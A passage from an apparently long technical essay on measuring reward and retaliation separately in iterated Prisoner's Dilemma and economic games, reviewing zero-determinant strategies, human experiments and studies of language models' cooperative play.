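Han and colleagues warn against reading p_CD − p_DC as a measure of reciprocity, a shortcut they say is common in the literature. The rate p_CD applies after a round in which the agent cooperated and the partner defected, and p_DC applies after the reverse. If p_CD is larger, the agent seems to treat defectors better than cooperators.

For a reactive agent the shortcut works. Its own last move has no effect, so p_CD is *q*, p_DC is *p*, and the difference is −*r*. But the two situations also differ in what the agent itself did, and in general

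p_CD − p_DC = persistence − reciprocity.

An agent that ignores its partner and repeats its own last move 90 percent of the time has a p_CD of 0.9 and a p_DC of 0.1. This 80-point difference looks like strong negative reciprocity, although the agent's true reciprocity is zero.

The same thing happens with the five models, where the difference is 4.5 points for Claude Haiku, 13.6 for GPT-5.4 Nano, 40.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 50.1 for Grok and 84.4 for Qwen. A researcher using the shortcut would conclude that all five cooperate more after a partner defects than after it cooperates, but only Qwen does.

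## Extortionate and generous programs with the same slope

The indices so far count moves, but a strategy can also be described by its payoffs. With some strategies, the pair of long-run payoffs to the two players lies on one straight line whatever the partner does. Press and Dyson (2012) discovered these strategies in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* and named them zero-determinant strategies. A strategy that exploits its partner and one that gives way to its partner can have lines with the same slope but different heights.

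### How one player can fix the line

In a long game, an agent's rate of cooperation is the same whether we start counting at the first round or the second. The agent's probability of cooperating in the next round, minus 1 if it cooperated in this round or 0 if it defected, therefore averages to zero over the game. Depending on the outcome of this round, the difference is p_CC − 1, p_CD − 1, p_DC or p_DD, where the first letter is the agent's own move.

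Now suppose the agent chooses its four probabilities so that, after every outcome, this difference equals

α × (own payoff) + β × (partner's payoff) + γ

for some constants α, β and γ. The difference averages zero, so the long-run payoffs must make this expression zero too, which is the equation of a straight line. The partner's strategy appears nowhere in the argument. Press and Dyson got the same result by making a determinant vanish, hence the name, and they showed that a partner with a longer memory can't escape the line either.

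Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, describe the line by a slope *s* and a baseline payoff *l*. For two players, the version in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* (Hilbe, Wu and colleagues, 2015) is

partner's payoff = *s* × own payoff + (1 − *s*) × *l*.

The slope is how much the partner's payoff rises when the agent's own rises by one point. The baseline, *l*, is what the agent earns against a copy of itself, since the two payoffs are then equal and must both be *l*.

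Extortionate rules have the lowest baseline, the payoff for mutual defection, and a slope between 0 and 1. If the slope is 1/3, the partner gains one point above the mutual defection payoff for every three the extortioner gains. Generous rules have the highest baseline, the payoff for mutual cooperation. With the same slope, a generous player falls three points short of the mutual cooperation payoff for every point its partner falls short. Tit-for-tat has a slope of 1, so the baseline drops out of the equation and both players earn the same.

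### The same slope for the rewarding and retaliating agents

Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen note that every reactive strategy is a zero-determinant strategy in the cost-and-benefit version of the game. Suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 3, the values Stewart and Plotkin (2013) use in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each player then gets 2 points when both cooperate and 0 when both defect.

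If the partner cooperates in a share *x* of rounds, the retaliating agent (*p* = 2/3, *q* = 0) cooperates in 2*x*/3 of them. It earns 3*x* − 2*x*/3 = 7*x*/3, and the partner earns 3(2*x*/3) − *x* = *x*. Therefore

partner's payoff = (3/7) × own payoff.

The rewarding agent (*p* = 1, *q* = 1/3) cooperates in 1/3 + 2*x*/3 of rounds. It earns 7*x*/3 − 1/3 and its partner earns 1 + *x*, so

partner's payoff = 8/7 + (3/7) × own payoff.

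Both agents have a slope of 3/7. The retaliating agent is an extortioner because its baseline is 0, and the rewarding agent is generous because its baseline is 2.

| Partner's behaviour | Retaliating agent earns | Its partner earns | Rewarding agent earns | Its partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2.33 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperates half the time | 1.17 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| Always defects | 0 | 0 | −0.33 | 1 |

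A partner that switches from constant defection to constant cooperation gains 1 point a round against either agent. But a partner that always defects against the rewarding agent scores as much as one that always cooperates with the retaliating agent.

The slopes agree because, for any reactive agent,

*s* = (*br* − *c*)/(*b* − *cr*),

which depends on the agent only through *r*. The slope is the difference index in another form, so a report of the slope alone can't tell the two agents apart.

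The baseline does separate extortionate programs from generous ones with the same slope, but it is different from the neutral rate *n*. For a reactive agent, the baseline is (*b* − *c*) × *q*/(1 − *r*), the payoff from mutual cooperation multiplied by the rate at which two copies of the agent cooperate. Of the agent's own parameters, only *p* and *q* affect it, so the purely rewarding and purely retaliating agents that share a *p* of 0.9 and a *q* of 0.2 have the same baseline, 4/3, as well as the same slope.

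Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen find that in a large evolving population with a positive slope, selection raises the baseline without changing the slope. A population of retaliating agents would therefore evolve towards the rewarding agent's line. But Stewart and Plotkin prove that, under weak selection, a generous zero-determinant rule resists replacement by every other strategy only if its slope is at least (*N* + 1)/(2*N* − 1) in a population of *N*. For 100 players the minimum is 0.51, so at least one other strategy could replace the rewarding agent's rule, whose slope is 0.43.

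### Sixty people against four programs

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested extortionate and generous programs against people. Sixty first-year biology students in Germany each played 60 rounds against one of four programs. The experimenters did not tell them how long the game would last or that their opponent was a computer. The game used the common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, with each point worth 10 cents.

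| Program | First move | p_CC | p_CD | p_DC | p_DD | Slope | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | Defect | 0.692 | 0 | 0.538 | 0 | 1/3 | 10 cents |
| Mild extortion | Defect | 0.857 | 0 | 0.786 | 0 | 2/3 | 10 cents |
| Mild generosity | Cooperate | 1 | 0.077 | 1 | 0.154 | 2/3 | 30 cents |
| Strong generosity | Cooperate | 1 | 0.182 | 1 | 0.364 | 1/3 | 30 cents |

The two strong programs do share a slope, and so do the two mild ones. Solving for α, β and γ from the four probabilities gives, in cents,

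- strong extortion: person's payoff = (1/3) × program's payoff + 6.7
- strong generosity: person's payoff = (1/3) × program's payoff + 20
- mild extortion: person's payoff = (2/3) × program's payoff + 3.3
- mild generosity: person's payoff = (2/3) × program's payoff + 10.

"Extortionate" and "generous" describe how much a program cooperates overall, not whether it rewards or retaliates. If the first move counts as neutral behaviour, the extortionate programs have an *n* of 0, so they can only reward, and the generous programs have an *n* of 1, so they can only retaliate. The worked example is the reverse, because its extortioner is the agent that retaliates.

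A person earned most by always cooperating, whichever program they played against. The incentive to cooperate was also similar within each pair. Moving from constant defection to constant cooperation would add 9.1 cents a round against strong extortion and 7.7 against strong generosity. It would add 15.4 cents against mild extortion and 14.3 against mild generosity. If only the size of the incentive mattered, people should have cooperated slightly more with the extortionate programs.

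People cooperated in 34.2 percent of rounds with the extortionate programs and 67.7 percent with the generous ones. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53 percent in the first ten rounds to 76 percent in the last ten. With the extortionate programs it rose from 30.3 to 39.7 percent, which could easily be due to chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program.

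| Program | People | Program earned per round | People earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | 19.2 cents | 12.8 cents |
| Mild extortion | 14 | 20.8 cents | about 17 cents |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 23.5 cents | about 26 cents |
| Strong generosity | 16 | 23.7 cents | 28.0 cents |

(People's earnings in the strong treatments follow from their total pay. Those in the mild treatments are the values that the lines predict.)

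Each extortionate program beat its human partners, as the theory requires, but the generous programs earned 18 percent more than the extortionate ones. The strong extortioner earned only about half of the 37.3 cents a round it would have earned if people had cooperated fully.

### Why people withheld cooperation

Hilbe and colleagues interpret the withheld cooperation as costly punishment. A person who cooperated 10 percentage points less with the strong extortioner lost 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents, a ratio of about 2.6 to 1. The slope sets this ratio, which in theory is 1/*s*, or 3 to 1. Punishing the strong generous program would have been just as cheap, but people had less reason to do it, because full cooperation gave them an equal share. Full cooperation with an extortioner earned a person the most money but also led to the most unequal result. More than half of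 the participants said afterwards that concern for equality had affected their decisions.

Much of the gap may come from people simply responding to their opponent's last move. They cooperated 81.1 percent of the time after their opponent cooperated and 22.0 percent of the time otherwise. In a long game, someone who always played at those two rates, whether or not the opponent was fair, would cooperate in 37 percent of rounds with the extortionate programs and 63 percent with the generous ones, weighting the programs by their number of participants. That accounts for about three quarters of the difference that Hilbe and colleagues observed. The calculation is rough, since the two rates are averages over everyone in the experiment, but people could have cooperated less with an extortioner just by responding to its frequent defections, without recognising the extortion.

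People's beliefs about the opponent and the length of the game also matter. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) ran the two strong programs again with 256 students. They varied the length of the game (60 or 500 rounds) and whether students knew they were playing a computer. Among students who knew this and played 500 rounds, the extortioner earned 2.94 points a round and the generous program 2.26. These students cooperated about equally with both, in 68 and 65 percent of rounds. In the other three conditions, students cooperated more with the generous program, and the extortioner never earned significantly more. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine, and that 60 rounds are too few to learn how a partly random program responds.

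Generous programs earned more than extortionate ones against people who thought they might be playing a person, but less against people who had time to learn that they were playing a fixed program. The slope would not have predicted which program would earn more in either case.

### Language models against the same programs

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight language models against the same four programs. The models are small (7 to 12 billion parameters) and date from 2024 and 2025, so their results are weak evidence about current frontier models. Three are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and two are ordinary instruction-tuned models. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program, with the common payoffs. The prompt included the exact number of rounds and an instruction for the model to maximise its own total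 score.

Jung and colleagues calculate two scores. Regime discrimination is the model's cooperation rate with the two generous programs minus its rate with the two extortionate ones. The conditional cooperation drop, p_CC − p_CD, is the model's cooperation rate after mutual cooperation minus its rate after it cooperated and the program defected.

| Model | Type | Regime discrimination | Cooperation drop |
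|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B-it | Instruction-tuned | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |

Qwen almost completely stopped cooperating as soon as a program exploited it. Llama cooperated more after being exploited than after mutual cooperation, and more with extortionate programs than with generous ones.

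Jung and colleagues also tried adding a reminder that the best move for one round may not give the highest total over the game. With this reminder, Qwen's discrimination rose to +0.80, mainly because it kept cooperating with the generous programs. They report no improvement for Llama, the instruction-tuned model, but they compare its scores with the average for Llama and Gemma. Compared with its own earlier results, Llama moved slightly towards zero, from −0.12 to −0.10 on discrimination and from −0.28 to −0.18 on the drop.

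Jung and colleagues point out that a low discrimination score can mean either indiscriminate cooperation or universal defection. Three agents that ignore their partner show how much the score leaves open:

| Agent | Cooperates with generous programs | Cooperates with extortionate programs | Regime discrimination | Earns against strong extortion | Strong extortioner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
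| Always-cooperate | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always-defect | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Olmo's +0.02 could therefore come from rates of 97 and 95 percent or from rates of 3 and 1 percent. The cooperation drop has a similar limitation. It is 0 for always-cooperate and undefined for always-defect, which never cooperates.

A middling score is nearly as ambiguous. The people in the 2014 experiment cooperated in 68 percent of rounds with generous programs and 34 percent with extortionate ones, so they would have scored +0.34, almost the same as DeepSeek's +0.33. DeepSeek may have cooperated at similar rates, but rates of 95 and 62 percent would give the same score, and so would 35 and 2 percent. Jung and colleagues don't tabulate the two rates for each model. Only a score near 1 narrows both rates to a small range. Qwen's +0.80 with the reminder,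 for example, means that it cooperated in at least 80 percent of rounds with generous programs and at most 20 percent with extortionate ones.

A high score also doesn't show that a model can tell a fair partner from an unfair one. Even a reactive agent with fixed values of *p* and *q* cooperates more with the generous programs, because they cooperate more with it. In long games, the rewarding agent would cooperate in every round with the generous programs and in 65 percent of rounds with the extortionate ones, for a score of +0.35. The retaliating agent would cooperate in 27 percent of rounds with the generous programs and in none with the extortionate ones, for a score of +0.27. Their scores are close, even though the rewarding agent cooperates far more with the extortionate programs than the retaliating agent does with the generous ones. Both agents have the same cooperation drop, 0.67,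 because for a reactive agent the drop equals *r*.

SODE contains something close to a neutral rate. In a separate test, models played a single round with a stranger, and in ten of the 1,010 trials they had no information about that stranger. In those ten, the reasoning models cooperated 60 percent of the time and the instruction-tuned models 20 percent. Ten trials are too few for a good estimate, but 20 percent fits badly with the idea that the instruction-tuned models cooperate with everybody.

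### Are agents that do not retaliate exploited?

Jung and colleagues worry that instruction-tuned models are "passively compliant", meaning they are slow to retaliate, so partners can exploit them in repeated play. Against the extortionate programs, these models' payoffs were more spread out, and the program often scored much higher than the model. The reasoning models' games mostly ended near mutual defection, where neither side gains.

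The programs' advantage is weak evidence for the worry, because an extortionate program forces it on any partner that cooperates. The models' long-run payoffs must all lie on the same line and can differ only in their position on it. A model further along the line earns more for both itself and the extortioner. Always cooperating earns 1.91 points a round against strong extortion, the most any strategy can earn in the long run. Retaliating would lower a model's own score without changing the program, which is fixed. Press and Dyson likewise conclude that resisting is useless against an extortioner who sets a strategy and never changes it.

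Retaliation can only benefit a program if its partner might change its behaviour in response. Partners that can adapt are also the main danger to always-cooperate, and that danger is greater than it appears from the four programs. A selfish partner that noticed it was playing always-cooperate would do better to defect in every round than to extort. It would earn 5 points instead of the strong extortioner's 3.73, and always-cooperate would get nothing.

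In SODE, reasoning models whose choice was private sometimes defected more against a stranger with the best possible reputation than against one with a slightly worse reputation. Jung and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to exploit very trustworthy partners. They also built groups of five copies of a model and told two of the five to keep cooperating and to respond to defection only mildly and briefly. Compared with a group without these instructions, cooperation among the other three copies fell by 12 percentage points for Llama and 9 for Gemma, as it would if they were exploiting the forgiving copies. But it rose by 14 points for Qwen and 12 for DeepSeek, and hardly changed for Olmo, so forgiving partners don't always lead to more defection.

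People may take advantage of AI agents too. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that people cooperate significantly less with a partner they know is an AI agent than with a human, though this "algorithm exploitation" does not appear in every culture.

An agent can also be extorted because it responds too well to incentives. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes agents that trained against varied partners and learned to work out the best response to each one during a game. A second learner could then extort them by making giving in their best response. When two agents that had learned to extort trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

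Whether retaliation reforms an extortioner depends on what the extortioner stands to gain. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had people play each other for 49 rounds. Without a bonus, people played generously and showed no clear extortion. When one player in each pair could win an extra €10 by earning at least 10 percent more than the partner, 10 of the 18 players with this offer succeeded. Their play resembled extortion, and their partners often retaliated by defecting. The extortioners did not give way, and in the last 19 rounds they cooperated less after a partner's cooperation than they had in the first 30. Retaliation did reduce their earnings, which were lower than those of the generous players when the bonus was excluded.

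D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, also saw people try to extort each other. The attempts succeeded only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Cooperation broke down in the other games.

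## Behavioural profiles with several numbers that still omit reward

Some researchers give each agent a profile of several scores instead of one index. A profile can separate reward from retaliation only if it includes some form of *p*, *q* and a neutral rate. A profile with many scores may still lack one of these, because several scores may measure the same thing.

### Five traits for three older models

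Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 in games of 100 rounds. Each partner cooperated at random with a fixed probability. The models are long out of date, but the profile has five clearly defined traits:

| Trait | Formula | Value for a reactive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nice | 1 if the agent is not the first to defect, otherwise 0 | Depends on the first move and *p* |
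| Forgiving | forgiven defections / (partner's defections + penalties) | Depends on *q* and *p* |
| Retaliatory | reactions / provocations | 1 − *q* |
| Troublemaking | uncalled defections / occasions to provoke | 1 − *p* |
| Emulative | copied moves / (number of rounds − 1) | *xp* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *q*) |

A defection is uncalled if it opens the game or follows the other player's cooperation. An uncalled defection by the partner is a provocation, and the agent reacts if it defects in the next round. The agent has an occasion to provoke whenever its partner has just cooperated. It incurs a penalty if it keeps defecting after the partner has defected and then returned to cooperation.

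Troublemaking is the only trait that isolates the response to kindness. Like its counterpart, the raw retaliation rate, it omits the neutral rate. The rewarding agent scores 0 on troublemaking, but so does always-cooperate, which rewards nothing. The purely rewarding and purely retaliating agents that share a *p* of 0.9 and a *q* of 0.2 both score 0.1 on troublemaking and 0.8 on retaliation.

Niceness depends partly on the opening move, but a reader can't recover the neutral rate from the niceness score. An agent that defects in round 1 and an agent that first defects in round 60 both score 0 if their partner has cooperated throughout. With a partner that always cooperates, the rewarding agent is nice in a third of games and the retaliating agent in almost none, even though the retaliating agent cooperates in round 1 twice as often.

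The emulative score is the similarity to tit-for-tat under another name. For a reactive agent it is a weighted average of two other traits:

emulative = *x*(1 − troublemaking) + (1 − *x*) × retaliatory.

It therefore adds no information to the profile of a reactive agent, though reporting it alongside the separate scores does no harm. For other agents the two sides can differ, because the emulative score covers all defections, while the retaliatory score covers only those that the partner started.

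The forgiving score is harder to interpret. Fontana and colleagues describe tit-for-tat as nice, forgiving and retaliatory. But tit-for-tat never cooperates in the round after a partner's defection, so the score presumably also counts defections that the agent forgives later, once its partner has cooperated again. On that reading, an agent that rejects two offers of renewed cooperation before accepting a third scores 1/(1 + 2), or one third, and forgiving is the only one of the five traits designed to cover behaviour beyond the next round.

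Fontana and colleagues found that Llama 3 cooperated less than 30 percent of the time with any partner that sometimes defected, and nearly always with a partner that never did. The model was rarely the first to defect, and the rule that best matched its play was grim trigger, which cooperates until the partner's first defection and then defects for the rest of the game. If the opening move counts as neutral behaviour, the difference in cooperation comes from retaliation rather than from rewarding perfect kindness.

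Grim trigger also shows that the troublemaking score can't distinguish an agent that keeps retaliating for an earlier defection from one that defects unprovoked. Grim trigger is never the first to defect, so it is perfectly nice. Yet in 100 rounds with a partner that cooperates 90 percent of the time, it defects after about 90 percent of the partner's cooperative moves, and each of these defections counts as uncalled. Llama 3 had the same odd mix of niceness and troublemaking.

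### Forgiveness and retaliation as one quantity

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered language models in a tournament with 240 classical strategies and concluded that the models were nice, provocable and generous. They say a player forgives if it cooperates in the round right after the opponent defects, and retaliates if it defects in that round. Their measure *q* is the number of forgiven defections divided by the number of the opponent's defections.

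They do not state the denominator for retaliation. If it is the same, retaliation is 1 − *q* and the two scores add up to 100 percent, except that nobody can answer a defection in the last round. Neither score measures how an agent responds to its partner's cooperation, so an agent could begin to reward kindness without changing either score.

The forgiveness and retaliation scores in the paper's appendix don't add up to 100 percent, however. Random play has 43.3 percent for forgiveness and 37.6 percent for retaliation, and always-cooperate has 0 for both. Two zeros would make sense if the opponent never defected, but last-round defections are too few to explain the 19 points missing for random play. At least one score must therefore use a different count from the one its definition suggests. Suspicious tit-for-tat has 100 percent forgiveness and no retaliation, the reverse of how that rule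 plays, so the rows may describe a model's play against each strategy. The paper doesn't publish the counts, which would settle both questions.

Singh and colleagues also list initial cooperation and uncalled defections among the events used in their scores. The rate of initial cooperation would give *n* for the opening move, and the rate of uncalled defections, as Fontana and colleagues define them, would give *p*. A reader could then calculate both reward and retaliation, but the appendix table includes neither rate.

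The paper also includes two scores from earlier work that depend on how cooperative the opponent is. The Eigenjesus rating gives extra weight to cooperation with cooperative opponents, so it does take kindness into account, but no agent can score higher than one that always cooperates. The Eigenmoses rating gives credit both for cooperating with cooperators and for defecting against defectors, so it again combines rewarding kindness with retaliating against unkindness.

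### Treating kind players well and treating others as they treat you

Molnar, Hammond and Fu (2023), in *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, propose four criteria for a just player, each with its own measure:

- It treats kind players well. The measure is niceness, the long-run probability that, after a round of mutual cooperation, the partner is the first to defect. If the partner's own *p* is *p*′, this is *p*(1 − *p*′)/(1 − *pp*′).
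- It treats other players well. The measure is its long-run rate of cooperation.
- It treats others well when they treat it well. The measure is *p* − *q*, which Molnar and colleagues call responsiveness.
- It treats others as they treat it. The measure is again similarity to tit-for-tat, which they call reciprocity.

Always-cooperate meets the first criterion and fails the last. Its *p* is 1, so its niceness is (1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*′) = 1 with any partner that sometimes defects after cooperation. Its reciprocity equals the partner's rate of cooperation, which is 0.1 if the partner defects in nine rounds out of ten. It treats all players as well as possible, whether they are kind or unkind.

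Molnar and colleagues want scores that don't depend on a particular partner, so they average each measure over all reactive partners, with every combination of probabilities equally likely. Their formulas give these averages:

| Agent | Niceness | Cooperation | Responsiveness | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding agent | 1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Retaliating agent | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
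| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Always-cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The rewarding agent and the retaliating agent score differently on niceness and cooperation, but always-cooperate scores at least as well as the rewarding agent on both. The two agents score the same on responsiveness and on reciprocity. The third criterion is worded only in terms of good treatment, yet the retaliating agent scores 0.67 on it without treating cooperators any better than strangers.

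None of the four measures uses the first move, so any two agents with the same *p* and *q* match on all of them, whatever their neutral rates.

### Every action after every action

In the CoopEval chart for the Traveller's Dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues show how each model responded to each of its partner's actions and to a partner with no history. The response to a partner with no history can serve as a neutral rate measured in the same game, so a reader can estimate both reward and retaliation from the chart.

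In that game, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims are equal, each player gets that amount. Otherwise, the player with the lower claim gets that claim plus 2 points, and the other player gets the lower claim minus 2. A model that answers a claim of 5 with a 4 is undercutting its partner slightly, while a model that answers with a 2 is not cooperating at all. A single cooperation rate could count both answers as defection, but the full distribution of claims distinguishes them.

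Tewolde and colleagues also ran a version of each game in which partners change every round and each model sees its new partner's recent record. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners that had just defected. If *n* is the rate of cooperation with no-history partners, the models retaliated against defection, but their reward measure was negative.

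A ceiling effect can't fully explain the missing reward. In the Traveller's Dilemma and the public goods game, every model except the two Gemini versions undercut its partners or contributed nothing in 50 to 100 percent of first rounds, so most models had room to cooperate more. But partners lack a history only in the first round, before the model has met any defectors. The record also covers three rounds, so a partner that cooperated last time may have defected before that. And the partner had usually been kind to somebody else, not to the model. This is therefore reasonable evidence that these models don't reward a good reputation, but weaker evidence about how they respond to kindness towards themselves.

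### Five rates for each model

The counts that Pal, Mallela and colleagues publish for the opening move and for each possible previous round give separate figures for reward and retaliation after the model's own cooperation and after its own defection. With the opening move as *n*, the results in percentage points are:

| Model | Opening (*n*, %) | Reward after own cooperation | Reward after own defection | Retaliation after own cooperation | Retaliation after own defection |
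|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 18 | −80 | 82 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 0 | −100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 0 | −46 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 0 | −2 | 74 | 44 |

Only Gemini had room to reward cooperation, and it did so as much as it could. The large negative values come from models that had just exploited a cooperative partner and often did so again. An overall *p* would combine these responses with those that follow mutual cooperation.

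Pal, Mallela and colleagues also varied the cost of cooperating while keeping the benefit to the partner at 10 points. Gemini's responses after its own cooperation show how much a difference index can hide:

| Cost of cooperating | Opening (%) | After partner cooperated (%) | After partner defected (%) | Reward | Retaliation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
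| 5 | 80 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 7 | 56 | 100 | 0 | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| 9 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The difference stays at 100 points while Gemini goes from purely retaliatory to almost purely rewarding. The whole change comes from the opening move, so Gemini may only have become less likely to open with cooperation when the cost is high, not more likely to reward it. Pal, Mallela and colleagues also asked the models for a move in a one-shot game, which provides a second candidate for *n*.

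Asking a model about every situation can reveal responses that would never occur in actual play. When the prompt included the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", GPT-4o never opened with cooperation. It cooperated 15 times out of 50 after mutual cooperation and never after any other outcome. That is a reward of 30 percentage points and no retaliation, whereas without the sentence the model retaliated and didn't reward. In a real game, GPT-4o would never have reached mutual cooperation, so an observer would have classified it as always-defect.

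The counts are less certain than 50 trials might suggest. The researchers chose settings that make the models nearly deterministic, so 50 identical answers show that a response is stable for one prompt, but not that it would stay the same if the prompt were reworded.

### Retaliation that lasts more than one round

Even *p*, *q* and *n* together can misrepresent an agent that remembers more than the last round. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a player that defected once and then cooperated, and GPT-4 kept defecting afterwards.

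In a ten-round game where the partner defects only in round 3, an agent that never forgives cooperates in the first three rounds and defects in the last seven, while tit-for-tat defects only in round 4. Both have a *q* of 0 and, if the opening move counts as neutral, a retaliation of 100 points, although the unforgiving agent's response lasts seven times as long. Six of its seven defections follow a cooperative move by the partner, which lowers its *p* to 25 percent and gives it a reward of −75 points. Its difference index is therefore only 25, against 100 for tit-for-tat, so it looks less reciprocal even though it retaliates more.

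An experimenter can measure such a grudge by having the partner defect once and counting how much cooperation is lost over all later rounds, compared with games in which the partner never defects. The prompt also matters here. In their review of earlier work, Pal, Mallela and colleagues note that GPT-4 would resume cooperation if the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes.

Their own study found shorter-lived retaliation. When the prompt described the previous two rounds instead of one, Claude Sonnet 4 defected even after mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before that.

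## Economic games that measure from a neutral point

The Prisoner's Dilemma has no neutral move, but economists who study human reciprocity have designed games in which the partner can also leave things as they are.

### The moonlighting game

*The Moonlighting Game* (Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner, 1999) is based on a worker who is hired off the books and has access to the employer's till. The worker can steal, do nothing or work. The employer can then pay the worker, do nothing, or go to court, which would hurt both of them.

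In the experiment, each player starts with 12 talers, an invented currency. Player A can take up to 6 talers from player B, give B up to 6, or leave both balances alone. The experimenters triple whatever A gives. B sees what A did and can return up to 18 talers, spend up to 6 on punishing A, or do nothing. Each taler B returns adds one to A's balance, and each taler B spends on punishment removes three. Neither balance can fall below zero.

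| A's act | A's balance | B's balance | B can raise A's balance by up to | B can lower A's balance by up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 6 | 18 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Does nothing | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gives 6 | 6 | 30 | 18 | 6 |

After a neutral act, B has 12 talers of room to reward and 12 to punish, so reward doesn't run into the ceiling seen in language models that always open with cooperation. The players are anonymous and meet only once, so B gains nothing by rewarding or punishing. A selfish B would do nothing, and a selfish A who expected this would take 6 talers, but none of the 60 pairs played that way.

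To see both dispositions in the results, put A's act on the horizontal axis, from −6 for taking to +6 for giving, and the change B makes to A's balance on the vertical. The reward curve lies to the right of zero and the retaliation curve to the left, and they meet at B's response to a neutral act. Abbink and colleagues report A's average final balance after each kind of act and how many players gave or took the maximum. Those figures put limits on B's average response:

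| A's act | Pairs | Change B made to A's balance | Cost to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took | 11 | −9.7 to −12.2 | 3.2 to 4.1 |
| Did nothing | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Gave | 42 | +3.8 to +5.6 | 3.8 to 5.6 |

(In one further pair, A took 4 talers and B responded by handing over everything. Abbink and colleagues leave that pair out.)

B did nothing in all six neutral cases, so the neutral response of zero was measured, not assumed, although the sample is small. Ten of the eleven players who faced a taker punished, and they generally spent more when A had taken more. Responses to gifts varied more. Of the 23 players who received the maximum gift, 7 returned nothing.

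Each B responded to only one act, so these curves describe the group, not any one person. To draw both curves for a single player, an experimenter can ask in advance how that player would respond to each of A's 13 possible acts. Economists call this the strategy method.

The comparison between the two curves depends on whether they show the change in A's balance or the cost to B. Punishment changed A's balance at least 1.7 times as much as reward did, but B spent about the same or less on it, because a taler buys three times as much punishment as reward.

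### A straight line through a bent response

A researcher with data like these may be tempted to fit one straight line. Suppose the partner's act is −1 (unkind), 0 (neutral) or +1 (kind), and three agents respond as follows, with positive numbers for helping and negative numbers for harming:

| | Only rewards | Only retaliates | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to −1 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.13 |
| Response to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
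| Response to +1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Slope of the fitted line | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Correlation | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Intercept | 0.27 | −0.27 | 0.27 |
| Slope below zero | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Slope above zero | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

As with the two workers in the gift-exchange game, the agent that only rewards and the one that only retaliates have the same slope, and here they also have the same correlation. When the three acts are equally common, the slope is

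[response to +1 − response to −1]/2 = (reward + retaliation)/2.

The response to a neutral act drops out of the slope, just as the neutral rate drops out of *p* − *q*. An experimenter who includes a neutral condition but reports only the slope therefore loses the information from that condition.

The line also misdescribes the agents. It predicts that the agent that only rewards kindness will have a response of −0.13 to unkindness, which looks like mild retaliation.

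The intercept does separate the agent that only rewards from the one that only retaliates. But the agent in the last column, which is friendly to neutral partners and responds equally in both directions, has the same intercept and slope as the agent that only rewards. Separate slopes on each side of zero distinguish all three:

response = *a* + *b*₊ × max(act, 0) + *b*₋ × min(act, 0).

Here *a* is the neutral response, and *b*₊ and *b*₋ are reward and retaliation per unit of the partner's act. The experiment has to include neutral acts to fix the point where the two lines meet.

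### One parameter for both directions

Some theories of reciprocity make the same assumption as the straight line. In the theory that Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger published in 2004, players care about their own payoff and also about matching kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024), which computes equilibria for games of this kind, uses the formula

utility = own payoff + *θ* × (own kindness to partner) × (partner's kindness).

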